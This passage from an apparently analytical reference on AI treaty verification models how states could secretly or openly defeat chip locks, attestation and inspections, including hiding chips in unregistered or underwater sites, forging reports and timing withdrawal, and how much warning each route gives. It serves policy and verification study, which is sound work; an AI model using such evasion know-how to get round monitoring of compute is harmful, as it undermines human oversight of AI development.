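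Smaller groups of chips can also fall silent together. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, where 0.051% of the switches that connect server racks to the network have a critical error or crash each month. When that happens, every chip in the rack loses its connection unless the rack has a second switch. The daily count of silent chips would therefore vary more than it would if chips failed independently. Alibaba also found that 0.057% of the links between servers and these switches fail each month. With one link per chip, a fleet of a million would lose about 19 links a day.

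The pattern of silence can help to identify the cause:

| Cause | Likely pattern | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Worn-out or defective chips | Scattered across sites, at a fairly steady rate | Inspectors examine the dead chips |
| Maintenance | Racks or halls that the operator named in advance | Reports resume on schedule |
| Power or network failure | One site or region, all at once | Outage records match, and reports resume |
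| Faulty update | Chips with the same firmware version, in several countries | Engineers reproduce the fault on a test chip |
| Expired key or failed licence server | Every chip that relies on that key or server | The issuer's records show the failure |
| Open defection | One state's chips, perhaps at many sites | The government announces it or refuses to explain |

A defecting state could imitate most of these patterns for a while. For example, it might wait for a storm and blame the power grid. That excuse would stop working if the chips still hadn't come back after power was restored, so the other parties would lose days rather than months.

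Disputes over licences could last longer. The issuer might report that a state had stopped requesting renewals, while the state claimed that the issuer had refused them for political reasons. Aarne and Petrie warn that whoever has discretion over licences could abuse it, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If the state sent its signed requests, and the issuer its signed replies, to all of those parties, the parties could check which side had stopped first.

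### The missing chips problem

Gradual losses suit a government that secretly diverts chips and reports them as missing. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem", and note that the excuse works only if some chips really do go missing. The number that a state could hide each year is roughly:

hidden chips = fleet size × annual rate of unexplained losses × uncertainty about that rate

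A million chips, a 5% loss rate and 20% uncertainty give the 10,000 from the earlier example. The other parties may not be able to reduce the failure rate, but they can reduce the share of losses left unexplained.

The register of chips and owners is the starting point, because it shows whom to ask about a silent chip. However, it covers only registered chips and does not show whether a silent one is broken. Aarne and Petrie think a census could find nearly all existing AI chips, but they concede that a government might pressure companies to falsify their records.

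Verified destruction does the most to solve the problem. A dead chip still exists, so the state can send it to a trusted facility to be destroyed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes that inspectors and unattended cameras watch the destruction. Alternatively, the state could store failed chips until they were obsolete. If the state had to account for every failure in one of these ways, and could do so for 98% of them, unexplained losses would fall from 5% to 0.1% of the fleet a year. With the same 20% uncertainty, it could then hide only about 200 chips. The facility would need to identify each chip by a physical mark that is hard to copy, because a dead chip cannot sign a cryptographic challenge. Otherwise the state could hand in scrap and keep the working chip.

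Random inspections test whether a state has the chips it claims to have. In Baker's version, inspectors choose identification numbers at random and the operator must produce those chips. If 1% of a fleet is missing, checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Operators would also have to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives, so they could not claim that a missing chip had just been shipped elsewhere. A cheating state could avoid being caught this way by declaring the chips lost or broken, but it would then have to produce the broken ones for destruction and explain the lost ones.

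Power-on logs and cameras are more useful for finding out what happened at a site. Inspectors could check a claimed power cut against the logs, but only if the chips come back on. Cameras can show someone removing a rack or opening a server. Aarne and Petrie propose that a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras, positioned so that the video reveals nothing about the computations. Cameras cover only the rooms they are installed in, and inspectors cannot tell a repair from sabotage on video if both involve removing the same part.

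Some chips would still disappear in fires, thefts and shipping accidents. The issuer could verifiably refuse to renew the licences for these chips, so an honest state would only have to prove that they would stop working, not where they went. This works only if the chips need a licence to run, rather than just reporting on their activity, and if the state can neither break the locks nor issue licences itself.

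### A graded alarm

Most unexplained silences would have innocent causes, so an agreement needs responses short of an accusation. Baker and colleagues list several in order of severity, from a request for clarification to penalties. One procedure based on these would be to begin with a private query, set a deadline for the explanation, send inspectors if the explanation is inadequate, and only then decide whether the state has breached the agreement.

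The query should be routine. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent commissions set up by some arms control treaties, where experts from both sides discuss ambiguities before they become political disputes. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier could inspect more chips at the suspect site, interview more staff or rerun more of the declared work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, sometimes responds to ambiguous findings by recounting all the nuclear material at a facility. A recount is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep good records.

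Nuclear inspections are also a model for deadlines. According to Baker, the IAEA's standard agreements required states to admit inspectors to declared sites at 24 hours' notice, and a later protocol cut the notice to two hours for states that accepted it.

Each stage takes time. Suppose the parties need three days to confirm that the chips are silent, and the agreement then allows five days for an explanation, one day's notice of an inspection, a week for the inspection and a week to reach a decision. They would reach a finding after 23 days. DeepSeek trained V3 in 56 days, so a state that began a similar run when its chips went silent would be about 40% of the way through by then.

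A lower threshold would start the process sooner but produce more false alarms. In the million-chip example, the parties might send a query whenever more than 172 chips failed permanently in a day, which is three standard deviations above the average. If the true failure rate was 5% and failures were independent, chance alone would trigger a query about once every two years. But if the true rate was 6%, an honest state would trigger a query about one day in four. The parties could raise the threshold to 203 to allow for this, but a state whose true rate was 5% could then remove 27 chips a day with little risk of triggering a query.

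The threshold can differ by stage. A query takes little effort, so a small anomaly could trigger one, while a finding of breach would need much stronger evidence. For large losses, the parties could skip stages and send inspectors at once, for example if 10,000 chips in one country stopped reporting without an outage to explain it. A separate annual limit on unexplained losses would catch some of the gradual removals that a daily limit misses.

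The parties would also have to decide how many missing chips matter. Nuclear safeguards aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material, and Baker describes cases in Yugoslavia and South Korea that involved far less. An AI agreement could set a similar threshold based on how many chips forbidden work requires, but would have to lower it as training became more efficient.

In an emergency, Baker and colleagues would let the verifier demand that a state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. This would stop forbidden training on the declared chips, but a false alarm could be very expensive for the state. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations, so that a state could not commit many small violations that add up to a large one and go unpenalized.

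### Refusing an inspection

A compliant state can usually clear itself by letting inspectors in, so a refusal is further evidence of defection. The more often compliant states refuse, the weaker that evidence is. Suppose other states initially put the chance of a breakout at 1%, and then 10,000 chips go silent without explanation. If this is ten times as likely to happen in a defecting state as in a compliant one, the chance rises to about 9%. If a defector is also 20 times as likely to refuse an inspection, a refusal raises it to about 67%. These ratios are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the refusal adds new information. A secretive but compliant government might leave the silence unexplained and turn inspectors away for the same reason, such as protecting a military site, in which case 67% would be too high.

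A refusal to allow an inspection would be more informative if the agreement had already settled which sites inspectors may visit, what they may see and how much notice they must give. A state that had accepted those terms would find it harder to cite secrecy as a reason to refuse. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a procedural violation. A procedural rule would let them respond without proving what the silent chips were doing, although governments would probably still argue about who was to blame, as they have over nuclear seals and cameras.

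## How much warning does open defeat give, compared with secret defeat?

How much warning other states get depends on how early in a breakout they find out. Open defeat is visible near the beginning, when chips stop attesting or renewing their licences. Secret defeat may be discovered at any stage, or never. No state has yet broken out of an AI agreement, so any comparison of the two has to use a hypothetical example.

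### The stages of a breakout

Suppose a state has a million registered chips under a ruleset-based agreement. To build a forbidden model, it needs 100,000 unlocked chips for 120 days. Its engineers can open and modify 1,000 chips a day, so unlocking 100,000 takes them 100 days. The breakout therefore lasts 220 days, from the first modified chip to the forbidden model.

| Stage | Day | What others see if the defeat is open | What others see if the defeat is secret |
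|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers find a method | Before day 0 | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| They alter the first chips | 0 | Attestations or renewals stop | Normal signals, though an inspector might pick an altered chip |
| They have altered enough chips | 100 | The breakout is already known | Normal signals, with more altered chips for inspectors to find |
| Forbidden development begins | 100 | The breakout is already known | Perhaps unexplained power use or missing researchers |
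| The state has the capability | 220 | The state may announce it | Possibly nothing until the state uses it |

A state's search for a way to defeat the safeguards looks the same from outside whether it plans to defeat them openly or secretly. Even a government that plans to break the agreement openly has no reason to say so before its engineers have found a method. The engineers could work on a few dozen chips in a laboratory and report those chips as failed.

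### Warning from open defeat

Assume that other states take 14 days to conclude that a breakout has begun. Confirming that hourly attestations had stopped would take only about three days, but governments would also want to hear the state's explanation. They would then have 206 of the 220 days left. For this kind of breakout:

warning time = (chips needed ÷ chips altered per day) + development time − detection time

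The state could not shorten the breakout much by choosing a different number of chips. The forbidden work takes 12 million chip-days (100,000 chips for 120 days). With 50,000 chips, the state would need 50 days to alter them and 240 days for the forbidden work, or 290 in total. With 200,000 chips, it would need 200 days to alter them and 60 for the work, or 260 in total. A faster production line would shorten the breakout more. At 5,000 chips a day, the state would have its 100,000 chips in 20 days, and the warning would fall to 126 days.

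Slower signals also reduce the warning. Suppose the chips do not attest, and the only signal is a 90-day licence that the state stops renewing. In the worst case, the engineers start with chips whose licences have just been renewed, so no licence lapses until day 90. If the other states need seven days to confirm the lapse, they have 123 days left. They would have more if the expiry dates were spread out, because some of the first altered chips would miss a renewal within days.

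| Type of open defection | Breakout time | Detection time | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips altered one by one, with frequent attestation | 220 days | 14 days | 206 days |
| Chips altered one by one, with only a 90-day licence | 220 days | 97 days | At least 123 days |
| Software flaw that unlocks every chip in one day | 121 days | 14 days | 107 days |
| Verification-based agreement, with nothing to unlock | 120 days | 14 days | 106 days |

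A lock that the state can remove from the whole fleet in a day gives one more day of warning than no lock. The long warning in the first row comes almost entirely from the slow physical work. Aarne and Petrie find it difficult to rule out a software or firmware flaw that would make that work unnecessary. Nobody can know in advance which row of the table would apply, because that depends on whether there is a flaw the designers have not found.

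### Warning from secret defeat

Suppose the state follows the same 220-day schedule in secret, and the other states have a 0.5% chance each day of discovering it. They have 170 days of warning if they discover it on day 50, but only 10 if they discover it on day 210. If they have not discovered it by day 220, they have no warning.

The average over all these possibilities has a simple formula. Let T be the breakout time in days and λ the daily chance of exposure. The chance that the secret survives to the end is e^(−λT), and the expected warning is:

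expected warning = T − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λ

The part after the minus sign is the average number of days the secret lasts, counting a secret that is never exposed as lasting T days. With T = 220 and λ = 0.005, the secret lasts about 133 days on average, so the expected warning is about 87 days, and there is a one-in-three chance of no warning.

In two-thirds of cases, the other states discover the breakout in time and have about 130 days of warning on average. In the remaining third, they learn of it only when the state already has the capability. The overall average therefore doesn't describe either likely outcome very well.

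| Daily chance of exposure | Expected warning | Chance of no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23 days | 80% |
| 0.2% | 42 days | 64% |
| 0.5% | 87 days | 33% |
| 1% | 131 days | 11% |
| 2% | 171 days | 1% |

For secret defeat to give the same 206 days of warning as open defeat, the daily chance of exposure would have to be about 7%. At that rate, few secrets shared by hundreds of people would last a month, and a government that expected such odds would probably not attempt secrecy. Open defeat is therefore usually much better for the states being warned.

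The formula slightly underestimates how long secret defeat would take, because hiding the work would probably slow it down. If the engineers could alter only 500 chips a day without attracting attention, the breakout would take 320 days. At the same 0.5% daily chance, the expected warning would rise to 160 days and the chance of no warning would fall to 20%.

However, a first clue is rarely conclusive. If governments needed 30 days to confirm it, the expected warning in the original 220-day case would drop from 87 days to 67, and the chance of no warning would rise to 39%.

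The amount of warning also depends on when the risk of exposure falls. Suppose the overall chance of exposure is still two in three. If all of the risk falls in the first 100 days, while engineers are altering the chips, the expected warning is 119 days. If it all falls in the 120 days of development, the expected warning is 47 days. Checks that catch tampering therefore give more warning than equally reliable checks that catch training.

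### Sampling the chips

A daily chance of 0.5% is only an assumption. The real figure would depend on what inspectors are allowed to examine, what intelligence agencies can find out, and how many people know the secret.

Inspectors cannot examine every chip, so they take random samples. If they test a share p of all chips and n of the chips are bad, the chance of testing at least one bad chip is:

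1 − (1 − p)^n

Aarne and Petrie apply this to chip production, where a state might try to secretly add compromised devices to the supply. They suggest extensively testing one in every 1,000 finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, there would be a 63% chance of testing at least one. (Their footnote mistakenly describes this as the probability that none is sampled.) They would also assign devices to customers at random, so that a state could not arrange to buy the compromised batch.

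With 100,000 compromised devices, the sample would almost certainly include some, but testers would also have to recognise the flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest reserving the most expensive steps, such as detailed imaging of the chip, for part of the sample. If only one sampled device in ten were imaged, and only imaging could reveal the flaw, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices would fall from 63% to about 10%. If a state had planted a weakness in the approved design itself, every device would match the design, so comparing them with it would not reveal the weakness.

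Sampling could be even more effective once the chips are in data centres. Suppose inspectors examine one chip a day, chosen at random from the state's million, and always recognise an altered one. On day 10, when the state has altered 1% of its chips, they have a 1% chance of picking one of these. From day 100 onwards, they have a 10% chance each day. There is about a 50% chance that they have found an altered chip by day 37, and a 95% chance by day 77. The average warning is about 180 days, which is not much less than open defeat gives.

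This result depends heavily on inspectors recognising the damage. If they noticed only one altered chip in ten, they would have to examine ten a day to do as well. Even ten a day is few enough that a state would be foolish to leave 100,000 altered chips where inspectors could select them for examination. It would do better to use sites that the agreement exempts, or to report chips as lost and move them, so inspectors would have to search for buildings instead of examining chips.

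### Searching for hidden sites

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates how many random visits such a search would take in the United States. Engineers can split a training run among many small sites that exchange updates only occasionally, which makes each site harder to notice. A site with 16 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, including cooling, or as much electricity as 20 households. Few businesses do that, so a site with its own electricity meter would stand out.

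Hidden chips are harder to find when they draw power through a larger business's electricity meter. Parshall assumes that the host business must use at least five times as much power as the chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip site. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 such sites to finish within two years. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them in that time if they checked fewer than 3,000 randomly chosen hosts a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety regulator carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

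The evader could improve its odds by hiding small sites inside much larger businesses. In this worst case for the inspectors, Parshall gives the number of visits needed each year for three levels of confidence:

| Size of the hidden training run | 90% chance of detection | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 33,142 | 39,966 | 52,943 |
| 10^26 operations | 5,350 | 6,748 | 9,780 |
| 10^27 operations | 621 | 804 | 1,220 |

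Smaller runs are harder to find because they need fewer sites. All these figures assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips.

Inspections with a 95% chance of detecting a breakout over two years have only about a 0.41% chance of detecting it on any given day. If a breakout took 220 days and all its sites were running from the start, the same inspections would miss it about 41% of the time, and the expected warning would be 75 days. Raising the chance of detection to 95% within 220 days would require more than three times as many visits.

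Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. According to Parshall, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s, at up to 4,000 sites that each drew roughly as much power as 16 AI chips. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

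BC Hydro wanted to find the growers, though, and a government running a secret AI project would not want its utility to find it. Parshall's results apply to a country whose grid data investigators trust. Foreign inspectors would need their own meters or some way to check the utility's figures. Without either, they would have to rely more on information from people.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

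Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for the people behind a secret project as well as the chips. An agency might notice that several leading AI researchers had changed their habits, investigate companies that looked like fronts, or watch factories that could be turned into data centres. Aarne and Petrie also cite nuclear cases in which intelligence agencies identified undeclared sites, including the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Israel found the reactor early enough to act, but the building was largely finished when it was bombed, which suggests that a state can hide a large construction project from inspectors for a long time.

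A secret data centre would need many people with ordinary jobs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with an accompanying report, lists researchers, operators, hardware vendors and air-conditioning technicians among the people inspectors could interview. Baker and colleagues add that suppliers' records could expose a site, since a data centre contains many specialised components besides the chips.

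Splitting the work among small sites makes each one less visible but involves more people. Parshall estimates that every 16-chip site would need a technician's visit about once a year, so 130 sites would keep one or two people busy full time. Electricians, internet providers and staff at the host businesses might also notice something unusual.

The effect of whistleblowers on the exposure rate is hard to measure. Suppose 500 people know about a project. If each has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of exposure is about 0.14% per day, or 26% over 220 days. If each has a 1% chance, exposure over the same period is about 95% likely. Nobody knows which figure is closer for a security service that picks its staff carefully and threatens their families. The calculation also assumes that people act independently, but a successful crackdown would silence many of them at once.

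Governments could try to raise these odds. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure and anonymous reporting channels, and sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project or to buy chips for one. It also suggests that leaders publicly declare secret frontier development a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it. This would give a reluctant engineer some grounds to refuse, but probably little protection if the same leader had ordered the project. The paper's proposal for better lie detectors is more speculative and depends on research that has not yet succeeded.

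If these sources work independently, their daily chances of detection roughly add up. A chance of 0.2% from inspections, 0.2% from intelligence agencies and 0.1% from whistleblowers would give the 0.5% in the example. The other sources could still catch a state that evades one of them.

### What a defector can do to shorten the warning

Open defeat gives 206 days of warning only if the defector follows the schedule in the example, and the defector has several ways to shorten that warning.

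The most obvious strategy is to prepare in secret and break the agreement openly only when the state is ready. Suppose its engineers need 180 days to find a method of altering the chips. If the state expelled inspectors on the first day of that search, other states would have 386 days of warning. Waiting until the engineers were ready to alter chips would reduce the warning to 206 days, and waiting until they had secretly altered 50,000 chips would reduce it to 156. If the state secretly altered all 100,000 chips and then announced its withdrawal, other states would have 106 days of warning, the same as under an agreement with no locks.

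The longer a state delays open defeat, the longer it risks having its secret work discovered. A small laboratory might face only a 0.1% daily chance of exposure, which adds up to 16% over 180 days. Altering tens of thousands of chips in secret would be much riskier. Many defectors would therefore be sensible to look for a way to defeat the safeguards in secret, then alter the chips openly.

Secret preparation also helps the defector after it leaves the agreement. Aarne and Petrie point out that, under a ruleset-based agreement, the other states' chips are locked too. If those states have not prepared their own way to unlock them, they may take a long time to catch up. They would spend some of their warning time working out how to unlock their chips, which the defector had already done.

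A defector could also start development before its engineers had altered all 100,000 chips. If it used each chip as soon as it was altered, it would complete 5 million of the 12 million chip-days by day 100. The remaining 7 million would take 70 days, so the breakout would end on day 170 and the warning would fall from 206 days to 156. If the engineers kept altering 1,000 chips a day after the first 100,000, the state would finish around day 155. These estimates assume that the work divides neatly among a growing number of chips, which is optimistic for a single large training run but more realistic for experiments and for generating training data.

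AI could shorten several stages. Models that are good at finding software vulnerabilities could do part of the search for flaws with far fewer people than the thousands of experts Petrie and Aarne imagine, which would also mean fewer potential whistleblowers. The chips' designers could use the same models to find flaws first, but they would have to fix all the serious ones, and they cannot repair a flaw in the circuits of a chip already in service. AI that helps with research would shorten the development stage. Even without that help, the stage would shrink if states kept building data centres during a pause, which Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models as a shrinking response window.

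### Chips that send no signal

Open defeat gives warning only if the state needs registered chips. A state that already has 100,000 chips nobody else knows about has no mechanism to break and no attestation to stop, so it can go straight to development. With a 0.5% daily chance of exposure over 120 days, the expected warning is 30 days, and there is a 55% chance of no warning. A smaller hidden stock would also shorten the warning. With 50,000 hidden chips, the state would need to alter only 50,000 more, and open defeat would give 156 days of warning instead of 206.

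In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider hidden chips the weakest point of agreements like this. They cite Epoch AI, a research group that counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million as well, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is ten times as many as the state in the example needs, although nobody suggests that a single government holds them all.

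Large sites are hard to hide from satellites because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels use. At 100, everything fits inside a 12-metre container. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that, but four sites are too few to establish the exact boundary.

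Those figures apply to sites that nobody is trying to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. They note that some aircraft carriers' reactors can produce more than that, so a government might be able to power a hidden site without the public grid.

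*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme version, a data centre on the seabed. It concludes that training on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be technically feasible there, but only under demanding conditions. The site would be much harder to find after construction than during it, though maintenance visits might reveal it. A data centre in a mine would be easier to maintain, and its builders could disguise the construction as ordinary mining.

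Building a secret data centre takes time, which can give other states longer to find it. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and a hidden one would presumably take longer. If the state in the example had to build a secret site first, 120 days of construction would extend its secret breakout to 340 days. At a 0.5% daily chance of exposure, the chance of no warning would fall from 33% to 18%. A state that built the site before signing the agreement would avoid this delay.

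Some researchers are more optimistic about finding hidden chips. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to control AI development together. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, and more by 2029. If one state held them all, they could be enough for three breakouts of the size in the example.

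*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to frontier AI, argues that a combination of methods would make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a distributed training operation secret. That is plausible for a company whose own government is looking for it, but less plausible for a government that controls the police, the power company and the airspace. Baker and colleagues warn that well-hidden sites with strong security would be hard to find with their methods, and that spreading training over many small clusters makes the problem worse.

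The hidden stock matters most at the start of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory onwards, the hidden stock cannot grow. Chips also wear out, and a state would have trouble replacing them. The warning from open defeat should therefore become more dependable over time, unless progress in AI reduces the number of chips needed faster than the hidden stock shrinks.

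### How long would an AI breakout take?

The 120 days of development is the least certain number in the example. DeepSeek trained V3 in 56 days, but the company knew roughly what it was building. A state trying to reach a new capability might fail several times before succeeding, or it might succeed sooner than expected.

*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts AI inspections with nuclear inspections, which inspectors can schedule according to a state's breakout time. It says there is nothing like "a mature science of predicting improvements in AI". New capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and researchers do not understand well how training compute translates into performance. An AI agreement would therefore have no sound basis for deciding how often to inspect.

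A proposal from September 2026 tries to allow for this uncertainty by limiting AI development so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. The reasoning is that an estimate of three years might turn out to be one year, which would still leave governments time to react, while an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months. According to the proposal, AI also differs from uranium because a better model can help researchers build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not help a state enrich the other half.

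Both of the proposal's examples involve an error of a factor of three. This is what an error of that size would do to the invented breakout, with a 14-day detection time for open defection and a 0.5% daily chance of exposing a secret one:

| Development time | Open defeat, chips altered one by one | Open defection with nothing to unlock | Secret defeat, expected warning | Secret defeat, chance of no warning |
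|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 126 days | 26 days | 39 days | 50% |
| 120 days | 206 days | 106 days | 87 days | 33% |
| 360 days | 446 days | 346 days | 280 days | 10% |

Locks that a state must remove chip by chip provide some protection if the forecast of AI progress is wrong. Even if development takes only 40 days, the engineers still need 100 days to alter the chips, and the treaty's designers can test that figure in a laboratory. Under a verification-based agreement, almost all of the warning depends on the forecast.

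The two-to-three-year target would help most against secret defeat. With a breakout time of two years, even a 0.1% daily chance of exposure would reveal about half of all secret attempts before they succeeded, compared with one in five over 220 days. But the proposal's author believes that, at current rates, AI able to improve itself without human help is one or two years away, so meeting the target would mean cutting the number of chips anyone may use, destroying some of the most capable existing models, or both.

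## When would a state prefer secret defeat, and when open defeat?

Open defeat usually gives other states much more warning than secret defeat, so a government that wants to win an AI race has a reason to avoid open defeat. But secrecy takes a lot of resources and may fail, and a state may also conclude that neither route is better than staying in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie compare defecting with complying in a simple mathematical model. The model includes only one kind of defection, so it must be extended to compare secret and open defeat.

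### When complying beats defecting

The model has two rival states or blocs. Each can comply or be the first to defect. Once the other side discovers a defection it abandons the agreement too, and the two race to build the most powerful AI. Complying is better than defecting first when:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The 1 on the right is the value of complying, which Aarne and Petrie use as the unit for valuing other outcomes. U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, so a U(W) of 2 means the state values winning twice as much as keeping the present balance of power. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over an AI system. P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins if it defects first and there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero, so the left side is the expected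 value of defecting.

In the main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, so U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. Complying is then better as long as the state estimates its chance of winning if it defects, P(W|D), at less than 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74.

The value of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. A state that valued resources in proportion to their quantity might put it between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. For P(doom), Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because the respondents were allowing for possible cooperation between states, and were probably not counting lesser catastrophes such as a war over AI. However, the state's decision depends on its own government's estimate, and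 a government that trusts its engineers might put the risk far below 10%.

The threshold is sensitive to both numbers. If U(W) is 2 and the risk stays at 10%, the threshold falls to 0.56, and the risk would have to rise to about a third to bring it back to 0.75. Aarne and Petrie also write that a state would comply whatever its chance of winning once P(doom) exceeds 1 ÷ U(W), but their inequality actually gives a limit of 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). The two agree only when U(W) is 2. For a state with a U(W) of 4, the risk would have to exceed 75%, not 25%.

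P(W|D), the chance that a defector wins, depends mostly on how long it can work before its rival reacts. If the rival reacts at once, both start racing at about the same time, and equal rivals would each have about an even chance of winning. If the defector gets a year's head start, its chance might be 0.9. Fast detection therefore brings P(W|D) close to 0.5, and at that value defection is not worthwhile in the main example.

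Quick detection deters defection less well when the rivals are unequal. A state that would win 80% of races without any head start keeps that advantage however quickly others detect its defection. In the main example, defecting would be worth 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08 to this state, which is more than complying would be worth. It would comply only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the weaker side offered concessions that made the agreement worth more to it.

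Aarne and Petrie call the model simplistic. They think one of its most important limitations is that it values defeat by a rival no more than a catastrophe, although most governments would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by an AI system. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the threshold would drop from 0.74 to 0.68. In the model, any detected violation also ends the agreement, while real violations range from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model. And above some level of risk in the model, no chance of winning makes defection worthwhile. But a state with a secure lead could slow down and make its work safer, which would make defection attractive again. Aarne and Petrie expect their general conclusions to hold after these corrections.

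### Adding the choice between secret and open defeat

The extension below is this reference's own illustration, and the chances of winning in it are invented. Suppose a state that defeats its chip mechanisms secretly has a 0.9 chance of winning if the secret lasts long enough, and 0.5 if other states discover it in time. A state that defeats them openly has a 0.6 chance. That is slightly better than being caught, because an open defector chooses its moment, while a state that is caught has to react in the middle of its plans. If s is the chance that the secret lasts long enough, then for secret defeat:

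chance of winning = 0.9s + 0.5 × (1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.4s

In this example, a state prefers secret defeat to open defeat when 0.5 + 0.4s is more than 0.6, so s must exceed 0.25. It prefers secret defeat to compliance when 0.5 + 0.4s is more than 0.74, so s must exceed about 0.60. Open defeat is worth 1.35 × 0.6 = 0.81, which is always less than compliance is worth.

If s is between 0.25 and 0.60, a state would rather comply than break the agreement, but if it had to break it, it would do so secretly. In the 220-day breakout from the previous section, an s of 0.60 corresponds to a chance of exposure of about 0.23% a day, and an s of 0.25 to about 0.63% a day. Secret defeat is the best option below 0.23% a day, and complying is best above that. Open defeat is better than secret defeat only above 0.63% a day.

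Secrecy also costs money and time. A hidden site needs its own power supply, the state has to forge reports, and it can use only people it trusts. Punishment matters as well, especially if other states treat a secret cheat differently from a state that leaves openly. This table shows how such changes affect the choice, with costs and punishments measured against the value of complying, which is 1:

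| Assumption | Value of open defeat | Secret beats open when s is above | Secret beats compliance when s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Secrecy costs 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Secrecy slows the work, so a hidden state wins 80% of the time | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| A punishment of 0.2 for open defeat and for discovered secret defeat | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
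| A punishment of 0.2 for discovered secret defeat only | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| A punishment of 0.2 for open defeat only | 0.61 | Any value | 0.60 |

Punishing secret and open defeat equally makes defection less attractive, but it also makes secrecy more attractive relative to openness, because an open defector is always punished and a secret one only if caught. If the parties want defectors to reveal themselves early, they should punish hidden violations more severely than open withdrawal. In this example, they could be somewhat lenient toward open withdrawal, because open defeat is worth less to the state than compliance even without any punishment.

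However, open defeat beats compliance if U(W) is above about 1.85. Even if U(W) is still 1.5, open defeat beats compliance if the state thinks the agreement is now worth less than 0.81 to it, perhaps because its rival has gained more from the deal. Open defeat is therefore most likely from a government that is very ambitious or that now sees less value in the agreement.

Gan models a similar gamble with different numbers. In that example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from its own undetected breakout and 1.0 from a contested race. If the rival catches a secret breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets only 1.0. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. The equivalent chance in the extension above is 40%.

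Both results suggest that inspectors do not need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. But if they had only a 32% chance and a government attempted a breakout anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Gan notes that keeping the chance of success below some lower level would take more monitoring than deterrence does. A party that doubts its rival's rationality would want that extra monitoring.

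### Conditions that favour secrecy

Nuclear proliferation provides the closest real evidence of how governments choose between secret and open defeat. *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Acton, 2014) lists six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden nuclear work that they were obliged to report. None had brazenly tried to divert declared material while inspectors were watching it, although North Korea later expelled its inspectors and reprocessed fuel they had been monitoring.

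Acton thinks the preference for secrecy is rational. The IAEA is so good at monitoring declared sites that a state would probably be caught removing even a small amount of enriched uranium, while a secret plant is harder to find. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, also considers a secret programme the greater risk, because inspectors would quickly notice enrichment on the scale needed to make bomb material at a declared plant. By the same logic, reliable attestation from registered chips would encourage a defector to use unregistered ones.

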